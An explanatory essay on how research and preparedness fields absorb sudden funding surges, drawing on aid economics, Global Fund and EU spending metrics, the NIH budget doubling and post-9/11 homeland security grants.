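# Absorptive Capacity When Money Pours into a Risk Field after a Shock

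## What absorptive capacity means and how it can be measured

Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money that a field can use in a given period before the return on the last dollar falls below an acceptable level. The idea matters most to a funder whose budget is about to double. Suppose a dam collapses, and a foundation that spends $10 million a year on dam safety research learns that it will have $20 million next year. Its staff know from experience roughly what the first $10 million buys, but they have to guess what the second $10 million will buy. They also have to decide whether to spend the extra money at once, spread it over five years, or train engineers who won't produce useful work until after public attention has faded.

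Legislatures and donors have faced versions of this choice after terrorist attacks and epidemics and, since 2023, amid alarm about artificial intelligence. Economists would call the sudden money a surge, a rise in funding much faster than the field's previous growth. People often fail to settle whether a field can "use" a surge because some mean spending the money and others mean getting results from it.

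### An idea from the economics of aid

The term comes from arguments over foreign aid. In the 1950s the economists Max Millikan and Walt Rostow proposed that rich countries offer poor countries as much capital as they could absorb, meaning as much as the poor countries could be reasonably sure of using productively. By the early 1960s some officials thought poor countries could absorb far more than they were getting. Others thought the aid on offer was already too much because there weren't enough good projects.

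*Absorptive Capacity* (Adler, 1965) defines a country's absorptive capacity as the amount of investment it can make at an acceptable rate of return while the supply of "co-operant factors" stays the same. Co-operant factors are what investment needs besides capital: skilled workers, competent managers, surveys of rivers and soils, and a government that issues permits on time.

So capacity depends on the minimum return a funder will accept, and is rarely a hard ceiling. If the funder ranks every possible project from best to worst and works down the list until the return drops below that minimum, the money spent by then is the capacity. A lower minimum means a higher capacity. Anyone who claims that a field "cannot absorb" $50 million is therefore assuming some minimum return, usually without stating it. Adler thought returns in poor countries started high and fell steeply, because the first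 projects were excellent and the engineers soon ran out. Returns in a small research field after a scare probably follow much the same pattern.

The curve also moves with time. In the short run a country can absorb only what it can put into projects that are ready to go. Over three or four years it can mobilise people and skills it lacked at first, and over a longer period it can train new ones. The limit also differs between parts of the same economy. The number of engineers in the highway planning office may cap spending on roads while irrigation can still absorb much more. The scarce input is now called the binding constraint, meaning the one whose shortage currently limits output. In a research field it might be laboratories, managers, grantmakers (people who find, assess and recommend grants on a funder's behalf) or mentors (experienced researchers able to supervise newcomers until they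 can work alone). Adler saw little use in general advice on raising absorptive capacity and recommended finding and fixing the specific shortage.

An exception is that some fields need an expensive shared facility before anything else works well, and for them doubling the budget may be better than a cautious increase. Similarly, a hydroelectric dam earns a poor return if nobody buys its power, and adding an aluminium smelter to the plan can make the larger investment better than the smaller one.

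Half a century later, the word still had two meanings. *Aid absorption* (Haider, 2018), a review for the British aid department, distinguished slow disbursement, where promised money takes years to go out, from the older sense of a falling return on additional aid. Economists had tried to find the level at which more aid does harm. Many settled on about 20% of a country's GDP, but the estimates Haider collected range from 8% to 45%. They mostly concern economic growth, only one purpose of aid, and many count emergency money sent to countries already in crisis, which makes aid look less effective than it is. Choi and colleagues, cited in the review, doubted that a country has an overall capacity, rather than a capacity for a particular objective. Their doubt seems right, and it applies to research fields too.

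Business scholars use the same phrase differently. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. That ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know, which is why firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. It has little to do with budgets, but part of the argument applies to surges. A firm that neglects a subject early may lose the chance to become good at it later, because its staff cannot see which new information matters. A funder that ignored dam safety until the collapse is in a similar position, because nobody on its staff can tell whether a proposal is good or only well written.

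### Where surplus money goes

When a field receives more money than it can absorb, five things can happen to the excess, often several at once. The dam safety foundation can serve as an example of each.

Money beyond a funder's absorptive capacity can sit unspent. For example, a foundation with $20 million to grant this year may employ two grantmakers, each able to assess $6 million of proposals a year with proper care. If they approve $12 million in grants, the other $8 million stays in the bank. This may be the best decision if the money will still be available next year. A public agency whose budget lapses in September cannot carry the money over.

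New money can raise prices. Suppose forty engineers in the country know how to model the failure of an earth dam. The foundation and a ministry bid for them, and salaries rise by half, but the same forty engineers do the same amount of work. Economists call this the price effect, the part of new money that raises pay and other costs instead of the amount of work done. Better pay eventually attracts newcomers, so the money is not necessarily all wasted. Aid economists worry about a national version called Dutch disease, in which large inflows push up prices and the value of the currency, which hurts exporters. The evidence for it is mixed, and a 2017 study by Temple and Van de Sijpe, cited by Haider, found no symptoms.

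The extra money can pay for weaker projects. In a normal year the foundation funds the best 20 of 60 proposals, and now it funds 40. Number 40 is a survey of reservoirs that another team surveyed two years ago. Suppose the first $10 million averts $4 of damage per dollar, the second $10 million averts $1.50 per dollar on average, and the last project averts 50 cents per dollar. The doubled programme still looks good, averaging $2.75 per dollar, even though its last project averts less damage than it costs. Marginal quality is the value of that last project, and it should determine whether to stop funding more projects. Presbitero's 2016 study of public investment, as summarised by Haider, found that projects begun during rapid scale-ups were less likely to succeed, but the effect was relatively small.

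The surge can displace other work, meaning that it draws away people, money or attention. Six state inspectors leave for better-paid research posts at the foundation's grantees, so dam inspections fall while papers about dams increase. A familiar example is aid donors poaching civil servants from the ministries they are trying to help. Lamb (2013) made displacement part of the definition in *Measuring Absorptive Capacity (MAC)*, where capacity is the aid "and attention" that a society can receive without significant disruption. The budgetary counterpart is supplanting, in which a recipient uses outside money to replace what it would have spent anyway. The state notices that the foundation is buying sensors for its dams, cuts its own sensor budget, and ends up with as many sensors as before.

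The money can instead build capacity that produces results later. Suppose the foundation supports thirty doctoral students. For four years they produce little and take up the time of the engineers who supervise them, so output per dollar falls. In the sixth year the country has seventy people who can model a failing dam. This benefit depends on continued funding. A sharp fall in funding after the surge, called a funding cliff, would leave the new engineers without support just as they became useful.

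Capacity can grow. Serie and colleagues, again as cited by Haider, reported that training ministry staff had in some cases doubled absorptive capacity within two or three years. But "building capacity" is also an easy excuse for a bad grant. Aid officials in the 1960s used unmeasured benefits to the rest of the economy as a similar excuse, and Adler quoted the economist Edward Mason's verdict on them: "an external economy is the last refuge of a scoundrel." A funder who claims to be building capacity ought to be able to count, some years later, how many more people can do the work.

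### What the measures can and cannot tell a funder

The most common measure is the absorption rate, the share of a budget or grant spent by a given date. It is easy to calculate but does not measure what the spending achieved.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has worked with the concept of absorptive capacity for years. According to *Absorptive capacity and disbursements by the Global Fund* (2006), its founders launched it in 2002 to raise money and pay it out quickly, when some commentators doubted that poor countries could use the funds. The Global Fund's *Key Performance Indicators (KPIs) Handbook for the 2023-2028 Strategy* (2023) defines the absorption rate as cumulative spending in the country divided by the cumulative grant budget. The targets are 75% by the end of a grant's first year, 80% by the second and 85% by the third. Rates start low because programmes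 take time to set up. For the 2017–2019 allocations, the rates were 62%, 70% and 89%.

An absorption rate is therefore hard to interpret without the age of the grant. The Global Fund (2025), using spending reports to June 2025, calculated absorption at 91% for one cycle of grants and 69% for the next. The later grants had been running for 18 months, and their rate was in line with that of the earlier cycle at the same point.

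Measured absorption also depends on which money counts as spent. A second Global Fund indicator, allocation utilization, covers money that the Fund has paid out or expects to pay out, and its baseline was above 93%. Unspent cash in a health ministry's account counts as used under this indicator but not under the absorption rate. Outsiders have often had to rely on data about the Fund's payments. Ziraba (2016), in *Low Absorptive Capacity of Global Fund Grants and Its Implications for Programming*, reported that the Fund had disbursed about 65% of the money in signed grants across 34 African countries, and called this a rough estimate of use. Aidspan, a Global Fund watchdog, warned that such estimates often exceed actual spending.

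Recipients can also manipulate the absorption rate. In *How the Global Fund helped countries spend its grants faster* (Jerving, 2019), the Fund's director, Peter Sands, complained that countries "fudge the figures" by extending the grant period. At the end of 2017 the Fund made countries use their money or lose it. Absorption was 66% for 2014–2016 and 75.4% for 2015–2017. Spending sped up, as intended, but these figures don't show whether the extra spending achieved much.

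The European Union's cohesion spending shows why a high payout rate can be a poor measure of absorptive capacity. The EU set aside €346 billion for its poorer regions and other cohesion projects in 2007–2013, and by early 2018 it had paid out 97.2% of the allocations. The European Court of Auditors, in *Using Cohesion funds money should not become an end in itself* (2018), described how governments reached that rate. They revised programmes repeatedly, split projects into phases, and put European money into projects that their national budgets already covered, which looks much like supplanting. The auditors thought some of these measures were aimed more at using up the money than at getting results. The European Commission had no full overview of the measures or their effects, so the amount wasted is unknown. Adler had seen the general problem in 1965, when he objected to inferring a country's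 capacity from the growth of its investment, because the new investment might have been a mistake.

A low rate can have good reasons. Sands pointed out that money is left over when the Fund negotiates lower drug prices than it had budgeted for, and that a more innovative project may start more slowly than a familiar one. Ziraba found that implementers held back spending because they feared their country would have to refund ineligible expenses. Evaluators who followed grants in eight countries for the Global Fund (2020) found that absorption averaged 61% after 18 months and correlated only weakly with meeting service targets. Many services continued despite the low spending because national health systems delivered them. Still, $538 million went unspent, which the evaluators considered a serious loss of opportunity. Uganda had budgeted $18.8 million for HIV prevention in the general population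 but had recorded only about $8,000 of spending by June 2019. The causes were largely ordinary ones, such as trouble buying condom dispensers and a delay in moving the supply of lubricants from one recipient to another.

Pay is a better guide to where the binding constraint lies. If salaries for dam modellers jump while those for other engineers stay flat, the field is short of modellers. But a rising wage bill can reflect both higher pay rates and more work, and separating the two takes a price index. Flat pay is also weak evidence that a field has enough skilled people. Adler observed that skilled people in poor countries were often scarcer than their wages suggested, and the same can happen wherever a public pay scale stops employers from bidding up salaries.

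Funders can also track the success rate of applications. It rises when money grows faster than the number of applicants, which means either that good proposals that used to be rejected are now being funded or that standards have fallen. The rate can also stay the same while proposals get worse. If the foundation doubles its budget and twice as many people apply, it will still fund a third of proposals, even if most of the new applicants have only just started working on dams.

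Absorptive capacity is defined by the quality of the last project funded, which is also the hardest measure to observe. Someone has to rank the proposals honestly and then predict what each will achieve. Adler thought uncertainty about future returns was probably the main reason experts disagreed so widely about capacity, since a project's backers played down the risks and lenders unfamiliar with local conditions exaggerated them. A funder can get a rough estimate by asking its grantmakers what they would cut if they had a tenth less money, and how much they would miss it.

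Outcomes don't settle whether a field has used new money well, because they come late and their causes are unclear. Adler described railway plans that combined expensive new rolling stock with closing unprofitable lines and dismissing surplus staff. Analysts credited the investment with all the savings, though a railway could have closed the lines and dismissed the staff without buying new rolling stock. Outcomes are even harder to interpret when disasters are rare, because a decade without a dam collapse is to be expected with an excellent research programme but quite possible with a useless one too.

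### Ten surges

The cases below run from the late 1990s to money that donors have yet to give. Two of them do not fit the pattern of shock and response well. The doubling of the US medical research budget did not follow a disaster, so it serves as a comparison case whose problems cannot be attributed to panic. HIV had been spreading slowly for two decades before a sudden political response led rich countries to pay for treatment in poor ones on a large scale.

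| Case | Date | Trigger | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical research budget | 1998–2003 | None | US federal government |
| Counterterrorism grants and terrorism research | From 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | US federal government |
| Biodefence research | From 2001 | Anthrax letters | US federal government |
| HIV programmes in poor countries | From 2001 | Political response to a slow epidemic | Rich-country governments, partly through the Global Fund |
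| US health departments | From 2020 | Covid-19 | US federal government |
| Research on Covid and future pandemics | From 2020 | Covid-19 | Governments and foundations |
| Private funding of biosecurity and AI safety | From 2020 | Covid-19, then rapid progress in AI | Foundations and wealthy donors |
| Training and jobs in AI safety | Mainly from 2023 | Rapid progress in AI | Mostly private donors |
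| Government AI institutes and independent evaluators | From 2023 | Concern about advanced AI | Governments and private donors |
| Donations from AI company fortunes | Expected | Rising value of AI companies | Founders, staff and investors |

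## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998 to 2003

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the main funder of basic biological research in American universities. In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double its budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration decided to do it in five. No disaster prompted the doubling, although some of the later increases were for biodefence, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The NIH keeps good records of who applies for its grants and who gets them, so economists have been able to study the surge closely.

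*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at about $14 billion in 1998 and $27 billion in 2003. Adjusted for consumer prices, it rose 76%, compared with 40% over the whole previous decade. Growth slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stopped. The budget hardly fell in dollars, but because prices kept rising, it bought 6.6% less in 2007 than in 2004. Elias Zerhouni, the NIH director, said that even pessimists had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation.

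### More applications for fewer grants

The NIH had no difficulty spending the new money. Most academic biologists depend on a grant called the R01, which pays for one scientist and a team of students and junior researchers. Between 1997 and 2003 the number of new R01 awards rose by 30%, and their average value rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000. Applications rose by 26%, so the success rate stayed close to 24%. The steady success rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because the NIH thought it right to fund about a quarter of proposals.

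Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. The figures below cover R01s and equivalent grants, and separate scientists who had never held one from those who had.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from experienced scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
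| Awards to experienced scientists | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Experienced success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH made fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget was nearly twice as large. It had already committed much of the money to multi-year grants awarded earlier, and was now funding about 46,800 research grants of all kinds, up from 33,700. A funder that commits its whole budget to multi-year grants while the budget is growing has little left for new ones when growth stops.

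Freeman and Van Reenen offer a simple model of why scientists applied more as their chances fell. Suppose a grant is worth V to a scientist, an application takes time and effort worth c, and the chance of success is p. One application has an expected net value of pV − c. A second helps only if the first fails, so it adds p(1 − p)V − c. If c is 0.1V, a top scientist with a 90% chance of success won't submit a second application, because the expected gain of 0.09V is less than the effort required. When that chance falls to 60%, the expected gain from a second application rises to 0.24V, which is well worth the effort.

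Each scientist is behaving sensibly, but together they write more proposals for fewer grants, which leaves them less time for research and for reviewing each other's work. In 1997, 55% of those who won a new R01 did so with their original proposal. By 2007 only 28% did, and the rest had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by a year.

### Why young scientists bore the cost

To explain the damage, Freeman and Van Reenen borrowed the "accelerator" model that economists use for investment in factories and machines. The number of scientists at work this year equals last year's number, minus those who left, plus the newcomers. A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% of them a year needs 50 newcomers annually to stay the same size. If a government wants 1,500 scientists within five years and the field grows by 100 a year, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the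 fifth. In the sixth year, with the target reached, it needs only 75. Students who began their doctorates when the field needed 170 newcomers a year finish when it needs fewer than half as many.

If the same field took twenty years to reach 1,500, it would never need more than 99 newcomers in a year, and the later drop to 75 would be mild. A slow rise is also less disruptive, because building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption grows with the square of the number built at once, building five together causes 25 units of disruption, while building one a year for five years causes five.

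A sudden increase would be better than a gradual one if most of the cost of expanding were a single irreversible outlay, as with Adler's dams and smelters. Early research can also make later research more productive, which is a reason to spend sooner. Freeman and Van Reenen mention both possibilities but doubt that either outweighs rising adjustment costs across a whole field. That seems right for biology, where expansion mostly means hiring people and setting up many separate laboratories.

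In American biology the newcomers are largely postdocs, researchers with doctorates who work on temporary contracts in a senior scientist's laboratory. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18% during the doubling, and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13%, but neither grew after 2003. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of those in the 2000s to find posts in academic research.

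This trend began before the doubling. The number of postdocs per tenured life scientist rose from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. The average age at which a scientist won a first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, and the share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen blame most of this on the organisation of research. They criticise the NIH for not using the extra money from the doubling to improve the prospects of students and postdocs. They suggested adding a small sum to every grant, which universities would save and use to tide researchers over when budget growth slowed.

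### A system that expected to grow

In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) attributed the trouble more to how laboratories are staffed than to the timing of one budget. Students and postdocs do most of the laboratory work, so a successful scientist trains far more people than the one needed as a replacement. Rising budgets hide the surplus for a while. If Alberts and colleagues are right, a slower doubling would have softened the eventual squeeze but not prevented it.

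Universities had their own reasons to expand. Federal grants reimburse overheads, which could include debt payments on new laboratory buildings. Universities could also hire faculty on "soft money", with salaries paid from the scientists' grants. A university could therefore build and staff a laboratory at modest expense to itself, as long as its scientists kept winning grants. When the money tightened, thousands of faculty members had to compete for their own salaries as well as their research costs. An interviewee in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants* gave much the same account, in which buildings, scientists and doctorates grew faster than the funds, and put the success rate for grant applications at 10% in 2025.

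Alberts and colleagues wrote that budget increases "are always rapidly absorbed and create a need for even greater increases." They used "absorbed" to mean spent. An absorption rate would have made the NIH look like an excellent recipient throughout, without indicating what was coming in 2004.

By 2014 the US biomedical research system had more than 40,000 postdocs, and the NIH had at least 25% less to spend in constant dollars than in 2003. Success rates for grant applications had fallen into the low teens. Alberts and colleagues argued that such low rates push applicants and reviewers towards safe, short-term projects. This claim is plausible, but it rests mainly on their own observations and conversations, so it is less well supported than their figures on jobs and ages. They dated the imbalance between researchers and funding from about 1990 and thought it worsened after 2003.

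They still wanted larger budgets, along with five-year spending plans and more permanent staff scientists. They also wanted to pay postdocs more, partly so that the higher cost would lead laboratories to hire fewer of them.

### How much of the money became pay

The most cited evidence on pay predates the doubling. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with scientists' wages from 1968 to 1994, using the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay, so Goolsbee expected some of any spending increase to end up as higher wages. He found that it did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended on defence. Mining and civil engineers saw no such gain, according to Forbes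 ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reported Goolsbee's estimates of how the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984 affected researchers' pay. Federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP, which raised physicists' pay by an estimated 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore higher wages. Companies without federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so some private research was probably displaced.

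However, a study of industries in rich countries and of French firms found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led to 4.3% more privately funded research, and that the increase reflected extra research jobs as well as higher pay. The study used changes in defence research to isolate the effect of public money. Its abstract is quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*.

A little algebra helps reconcile the two results. Romer starts from the fact that spending on scientists equals the amount of work they do multiplied by their rate of pay. Suppose the amount of work supplied is proportional to pay to the power e. If e is 0.5, a 10% rise in pay produces about 5% more work. Spending is then proportional to pay × pay^e, or pay^(1+e), so doubling it multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+e)) and work by 2^(e/(1+e)).

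| e | Rise in pay when the wage bill doubles | Rise in work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 5 | 12% | 78% |

The value of e grows with time. Within a year, a funder can get more work only from people who already have the skills, by persuading them to work longer or leave other jobs. Within a few years, scientists can arrive from abroad. The domestic supply of scientists takes longest to grow, because a student has to choose science, finish a degree and then spend another four to eight years on a doctorate. Even over a decade, the domestic response can be weak. Romer found that between 1986 and 1995 the number of American doctorates in science and engineering awarded to foreigners each year rose from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number awarded to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Students may not have known what scientists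 earned. When Romer's research assistant applied to sixty leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none supplied figures on its graduates' salaries.

In the algebra, every extra hour of work is equally productive. If the newcomers are less able or less experienced, output rises by less than the table shows.

The price effect in the NIH doubling looks smaller than an e of 0.5 would imply. The budget rose 66% in real terms when adjusted by a price index for biomedical research, and 76% when adjusted by consumer prices. Research costs therefore rose only about 6% more than consumer prices over the five years. The index covers more than pay, but a 59% jump in scientists' wages would surely have shown up in it. Immigration probably explains much of the difference. A large part of the increase in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the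 United States. By contrast, when American research budgets soared after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the supply of scientists was mostly domestic. Freeman and Van Reenen note that salaries rose greatly in that period.

So the NIH could get more junior researchers without raising their pay much. The binding constraint appeared later, when those researchers wanted their own laboratories. The average new grant grew by 59%, which matches the figure in the table only by coincidence. Larger grants also pay for more staff and equipment.

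### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

R01 applicants mostly propose their own subjects, so the doubling let biologists do more of what they were already doing. After a disaster, funders usually want work on a particular topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated the cost of directing research this way, using NIH calls for proposals that set money aside for a chosen topic.

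The data pair every potential applicant with every call, making 20.2 million pairs. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, dates the data to 2002–2009. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. Myers scored how closely each call resembled the scientist's earlier publications, using text-comparison software that gives extra weight to rare shared topics. Myers then estimated how much similarity and money each affected the decision to apply, allowing for differences between scientists and for the competition they expected.

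Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from earlier work took a fourfold increase in funding. That was an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Dinerstein compares this small move to switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, with the same animal and the same approach. Similarity to a call mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

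These calls offered one-off grants, typically for four years, and many scientists went back to their old subjects when the money ran out. A programme that looked permanent might persuade scientists to move further from those subjects, since they would have longer to use new equipment and skills. Myers also found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. The estimate covers only the decision to apply, not whether scientists do worse work after changing field. Covid research offers better evidence on that question.

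### What the doubling bought

Most scientists believed that the doubling sped up the production of knowledge. Alberts and colleagues, though otherwise pessimistic, called the period a golden age and cited rapid DNA sequencing and better imaging. But they credited half a century of public support, and the effect of the five years of doubling is hard to separate from the rest.

Frederick Sachs, cited by Freeman and Van Reenen, found that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no jump to match the surge in funding. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers did not increase either, although their share of the basic research budget had grown. Counts of papers miss improvements in quality, however, and nobody knows how many papers a flat budget would have produced. Jacob and Lefgren, also cited there, compared scientists who narrowly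 won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that a grant added little to a scientist's output, though it added more for young scientists. This comparison isolates the effect of funding better, but only for individual grants. A scientist who just misses one grant can often find other money, so the comparison probably understates what the NIH budget achieves as a whole.

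The strongest evidence in favour of the doubling covers a much longer period. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant postwar change in research appropriations at five large federal agencies. They found that increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity, with implied returns of 140% to 210%. If haste had halved the value of the NIH doubling, a return at the bottom of that range would still have been 70%. However, the estimate is for the whole postwar period, and the last billion dollars added in 2003 may have earned much less.

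The extra money also paid to train scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen expected most postdocs to end up in research jobs outside universities. Training a biologist on an NIH grant is hardly a waste of public money if that biologist goes on to develop drugs for a company. But Alberts and colleagues thought that a growing number of people with doctorates were in jobs that made little use of their training. A slower rise to the same budget would probably have trained nearly as many scientists and given more of them a realistic chance of running a laboratory.

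## Counterterrorism grants and terrorism research after 9/11

When the NIH's budget doubled, the money went through a system that already funded thousands of laboratories. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress increased counterterrorism grants much faster and sent the money through a small office in the Justice Department. The Office for Domestic Preparedness, founded in 1998, helped police, fire and ambulance services prepare for terrorist attacks. Its grants to states and cities grew from about $91 million in 2001 to about $2.7 billion in 2003, a thirtyfold rise. Halfway through this growth, the office moved to the new Department of Homeland Security.

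The government also paid universities to study terrorism. Procedures and a shortage of staff delayed the preparedness grants. Researchers, by contrast, could start writing almost at once and were limited mainly by a lack of data.

### How a dollar reached a fire department

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, followed the grants through five states and 19 local governments. The table draws on GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) and compares the 2002 grants with the second round of 2003, for which Congress had set deadlines.

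| Step | 2002 grants | Second round of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal office opens applications | 123 days | Within 15 days |
| States apply | 81 days on average | 23 days on average |
| Federal office approves | 21 days on average | Over 90% within 14 days |
| States pass money to localities | 91 days in one state, 305 in another | 45-day limit, which 31 of 56 states and territories said they met |

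The 2002 column adds up to 10 to 17 months between Congress voting the money and a town being able to claim it. Some states waited longer because they could not pass on or spend their grants until the federal office had approved detailed budgets. Getting that approval took 1 to 21 months.

Even after a grant became available, a town could wait months before buying anything. One city learned in July 2003 that its grant was available, and its council took almost four months to vote to accept it. If a state legislature had to approve the spending and was out of session, that could add at least four months. Competitive bidding came next and could also take months. After a fire department ordered its equipment, it sent the paperwork to the state, which claimed the money from the federal government. The Treasury usually paid within 48 hours.

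By the end of July 2004, states had drawn 34% of the $2.38 billion in statewide grants for 2002 and 2003. A separate programme for large cities had paid out only 21% of its $596 million, mostly to New York, and without New York the figure was under 4%. The federal office had sent one batch of this money directly to seven urban areas, which had drawn just 4% of it, so bypassing the states evidently did not prevent the delay. GAO did not check these figures for reliability, and they understate recipients' progress because equipment on order counts as unspent until someone claims the money for it.

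Some remedies helped. Several states negotiated contracts that any town could use, so towns did not have to run their own bidding. But Congress wanted local governments to control most of the money, so from 2004 a state needed a written agreement with each town whose share it kept. One state gave up central purchasing because signing all the agreements might have taken years.

### Too few people to judge the requests

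The federal office had 146 authorised positions but had filled only 63 by the end of the 2003 fiscal year. That was one employee for every $42 million in state and city grants awarded that year. A hiring freeze, slow security clearances and competition from contractors and the rest of the new department made recruitment harder. Officials told GAO they had stopped formal visits to grantees after the attacks because they had too much other work. The department disputed this and said its staff had stayed in almost daily contact with the states.

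Local governments were short of administrators as well. The rules for the largest round of grants limited administrative costs to 3%. The head of emergency services in Marin County, California, put the cost of running a $500,000 grant at about $40,000, or 8%. The Center for Public Integrity's *Homeland Security marked by waste, lack of oversight* (2009) reported that Oakland had one person in charge of its whole programme and nobody to inventory equipment worth millions of dollars. Congress had wanted the money to go to firefighters and police officers instead of clerks. A low limit on overheads makes sense for a programme that is already running well, but in a surge it leaves too little money for choosing and tracking purchases.

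The requests were little help in deciding what to fund. In 2003 the federal office asked every state what equipment it needed, and told local officials to ignore how much money was available and how long it would take to spend. The requests totaled $352.6 billion, against about $2.1 billion in statewide grants that year. One state's list was nearly 300 times as large as its grant. That state's grant managers thought local officials had misunderstood the word "threat", but sent the total to Washington anyway.

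A list like this can justify any budget, and because it did not rank projects, it did not help in judging absorptive capacity. The office also lacked a national standard of preparedness, such as how many people an hour a city should be able to decontaminate after a chemical attack. It began drafting such standards only after most of the first surge of money had gone out.

Congress had also fixed much of the distribution in advance. Each state, along with Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, received 0.75% of the statewide money before the office divided the rest by population. These minimums, together with smaller ones for four territories, committed 40% of the total without regard to population or risk. Wyoming's grants for 2002 and 2003 came to roughly $40 per resident, and California's to about $5. If the two states began with similar needs per head, the last dollar spent in Wyoming must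 have bought much less than the last dollar spent in California.

Later formulas took more account of risk. Jenkins (2008) described one model in *Homeland Security*, testimony for GAO. It gave 20% of its weight to the threat of attack and 80% to vulnerability and consequences. But the Department of Homeland Security scored every state and city as equally vulnerable, so the model could rank places by how bad an attack would be but could not show where another $1 million would reduce the danger most.

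### The unspent billions

The backlog became a political issue in 2007. Almost $5 billion of the $16.04 billion that Congress had approved for states and Washington, D.C. for 2002 to 2007 was still in federal accounts, according to American City & County's *Post-9/11 State Grants Going Unspent*. Hal Rogers, a Republican congressman on the subcommittee responsible for the grants, asked why anyone would put more billions "in the hopper when it's full already". The Bush administration had requested $2.2 billion for the next year, and the House voted to nearly double that amount.

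By January 2008, about $7 billion was unspent out of $19.6 billion, a total that covers more kinds of grant. Jenkins's testimony breaks the figures down by grant year.

| Grant year | Awarded | Unspent in January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $0.90 billion | 1% |
| 2003 | $4.21 billion | 3% |
| 2004 | $4.12 billion | 6% |
| 2005 | $3.61 billion | 27% |
| 2006 | $2.87 billion | 68% |
| 2007 | $3.85 billion | 97% |

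About four-fifths of the unspent money came from the two most recent years, and the department had announced the main 2007 awards only in May. Recipients had spent nearly all the money from the first years of the surge. The grants averaged $3.3 billion a year. If grant money typically takes two years to spend, a backlog of about $6.5 billion is normal, and the actual backlog was only slightly larger.

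States attributed the delay to manufacturers' long waiting lists and the years needed to build new radio networks. Pennsylvania blamed strict bidding rules, and some Tennessee towns could not raise the matching funds required to use the federal money. These explanations are convincing, so the backlog is poor evidence of waste. Rogers still had a point, because doubling the next year's grants would have done little to speed up purchases already stuck in procurement. GAO could not tell whether recipients had started spending the money faster, because the department's spending records were inconsistent from year to year.

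### What the grants bought

Marin County received more than $100,000 in surveillance equipment to protect its water system. Four years later, state inspectors found over $67,000 of it still in the original packaging. The rest had gone to an alarm system for remote tanks and pumps, but the hilly terrain kept the system from working. All of this money would still count as successfully used in an absorption rate.

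Another group of officials in California spent more than $74,000 on 55 large televisions for training but never bought the training system. When federal inspectors visited, every television was showing the same channel, according to Government Executive's *9/11 led to spending binge on homeland security grants*. In Texas, the inspectors found a $250,000 emergency trailer that had hardly moved since its purchase because it was too big.

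Stories like these are easy to collect about any large programme. The California reporters read 160 inspection reports covering about $550 million of spending and counted more than $15 million in questionable costs, which is under 3%. Inspectors judged much of the spending proper, and some of the questionable items only lacked paperwork. A state audit in Colorado found a higher share, with 13% of $15.8 million misspent.

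However, inspectors mainly checked whether purchases followed the rules. A county could buy an approved bomb robot through fair bidding and keep every receipt, even if it never needed the robot. Compliance records would miss most of the spending with low marginal quality, so 3% is a poor estimate of total waste. California also didn't start site visits until 2006, after many of the grants had been spent, and it often let a county keep disallowed money if the county bought something permitted instead.

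Los Angeles County changed its plans for three grants totaling nearly $70 million at least 392 times in one year. State inspectors concluded that the county had no sound justification for its investments. County officials replied that even a small leftover sum counted as a modification. Both could be right, since a county that had to submit plans quickly would have had to revise many later.

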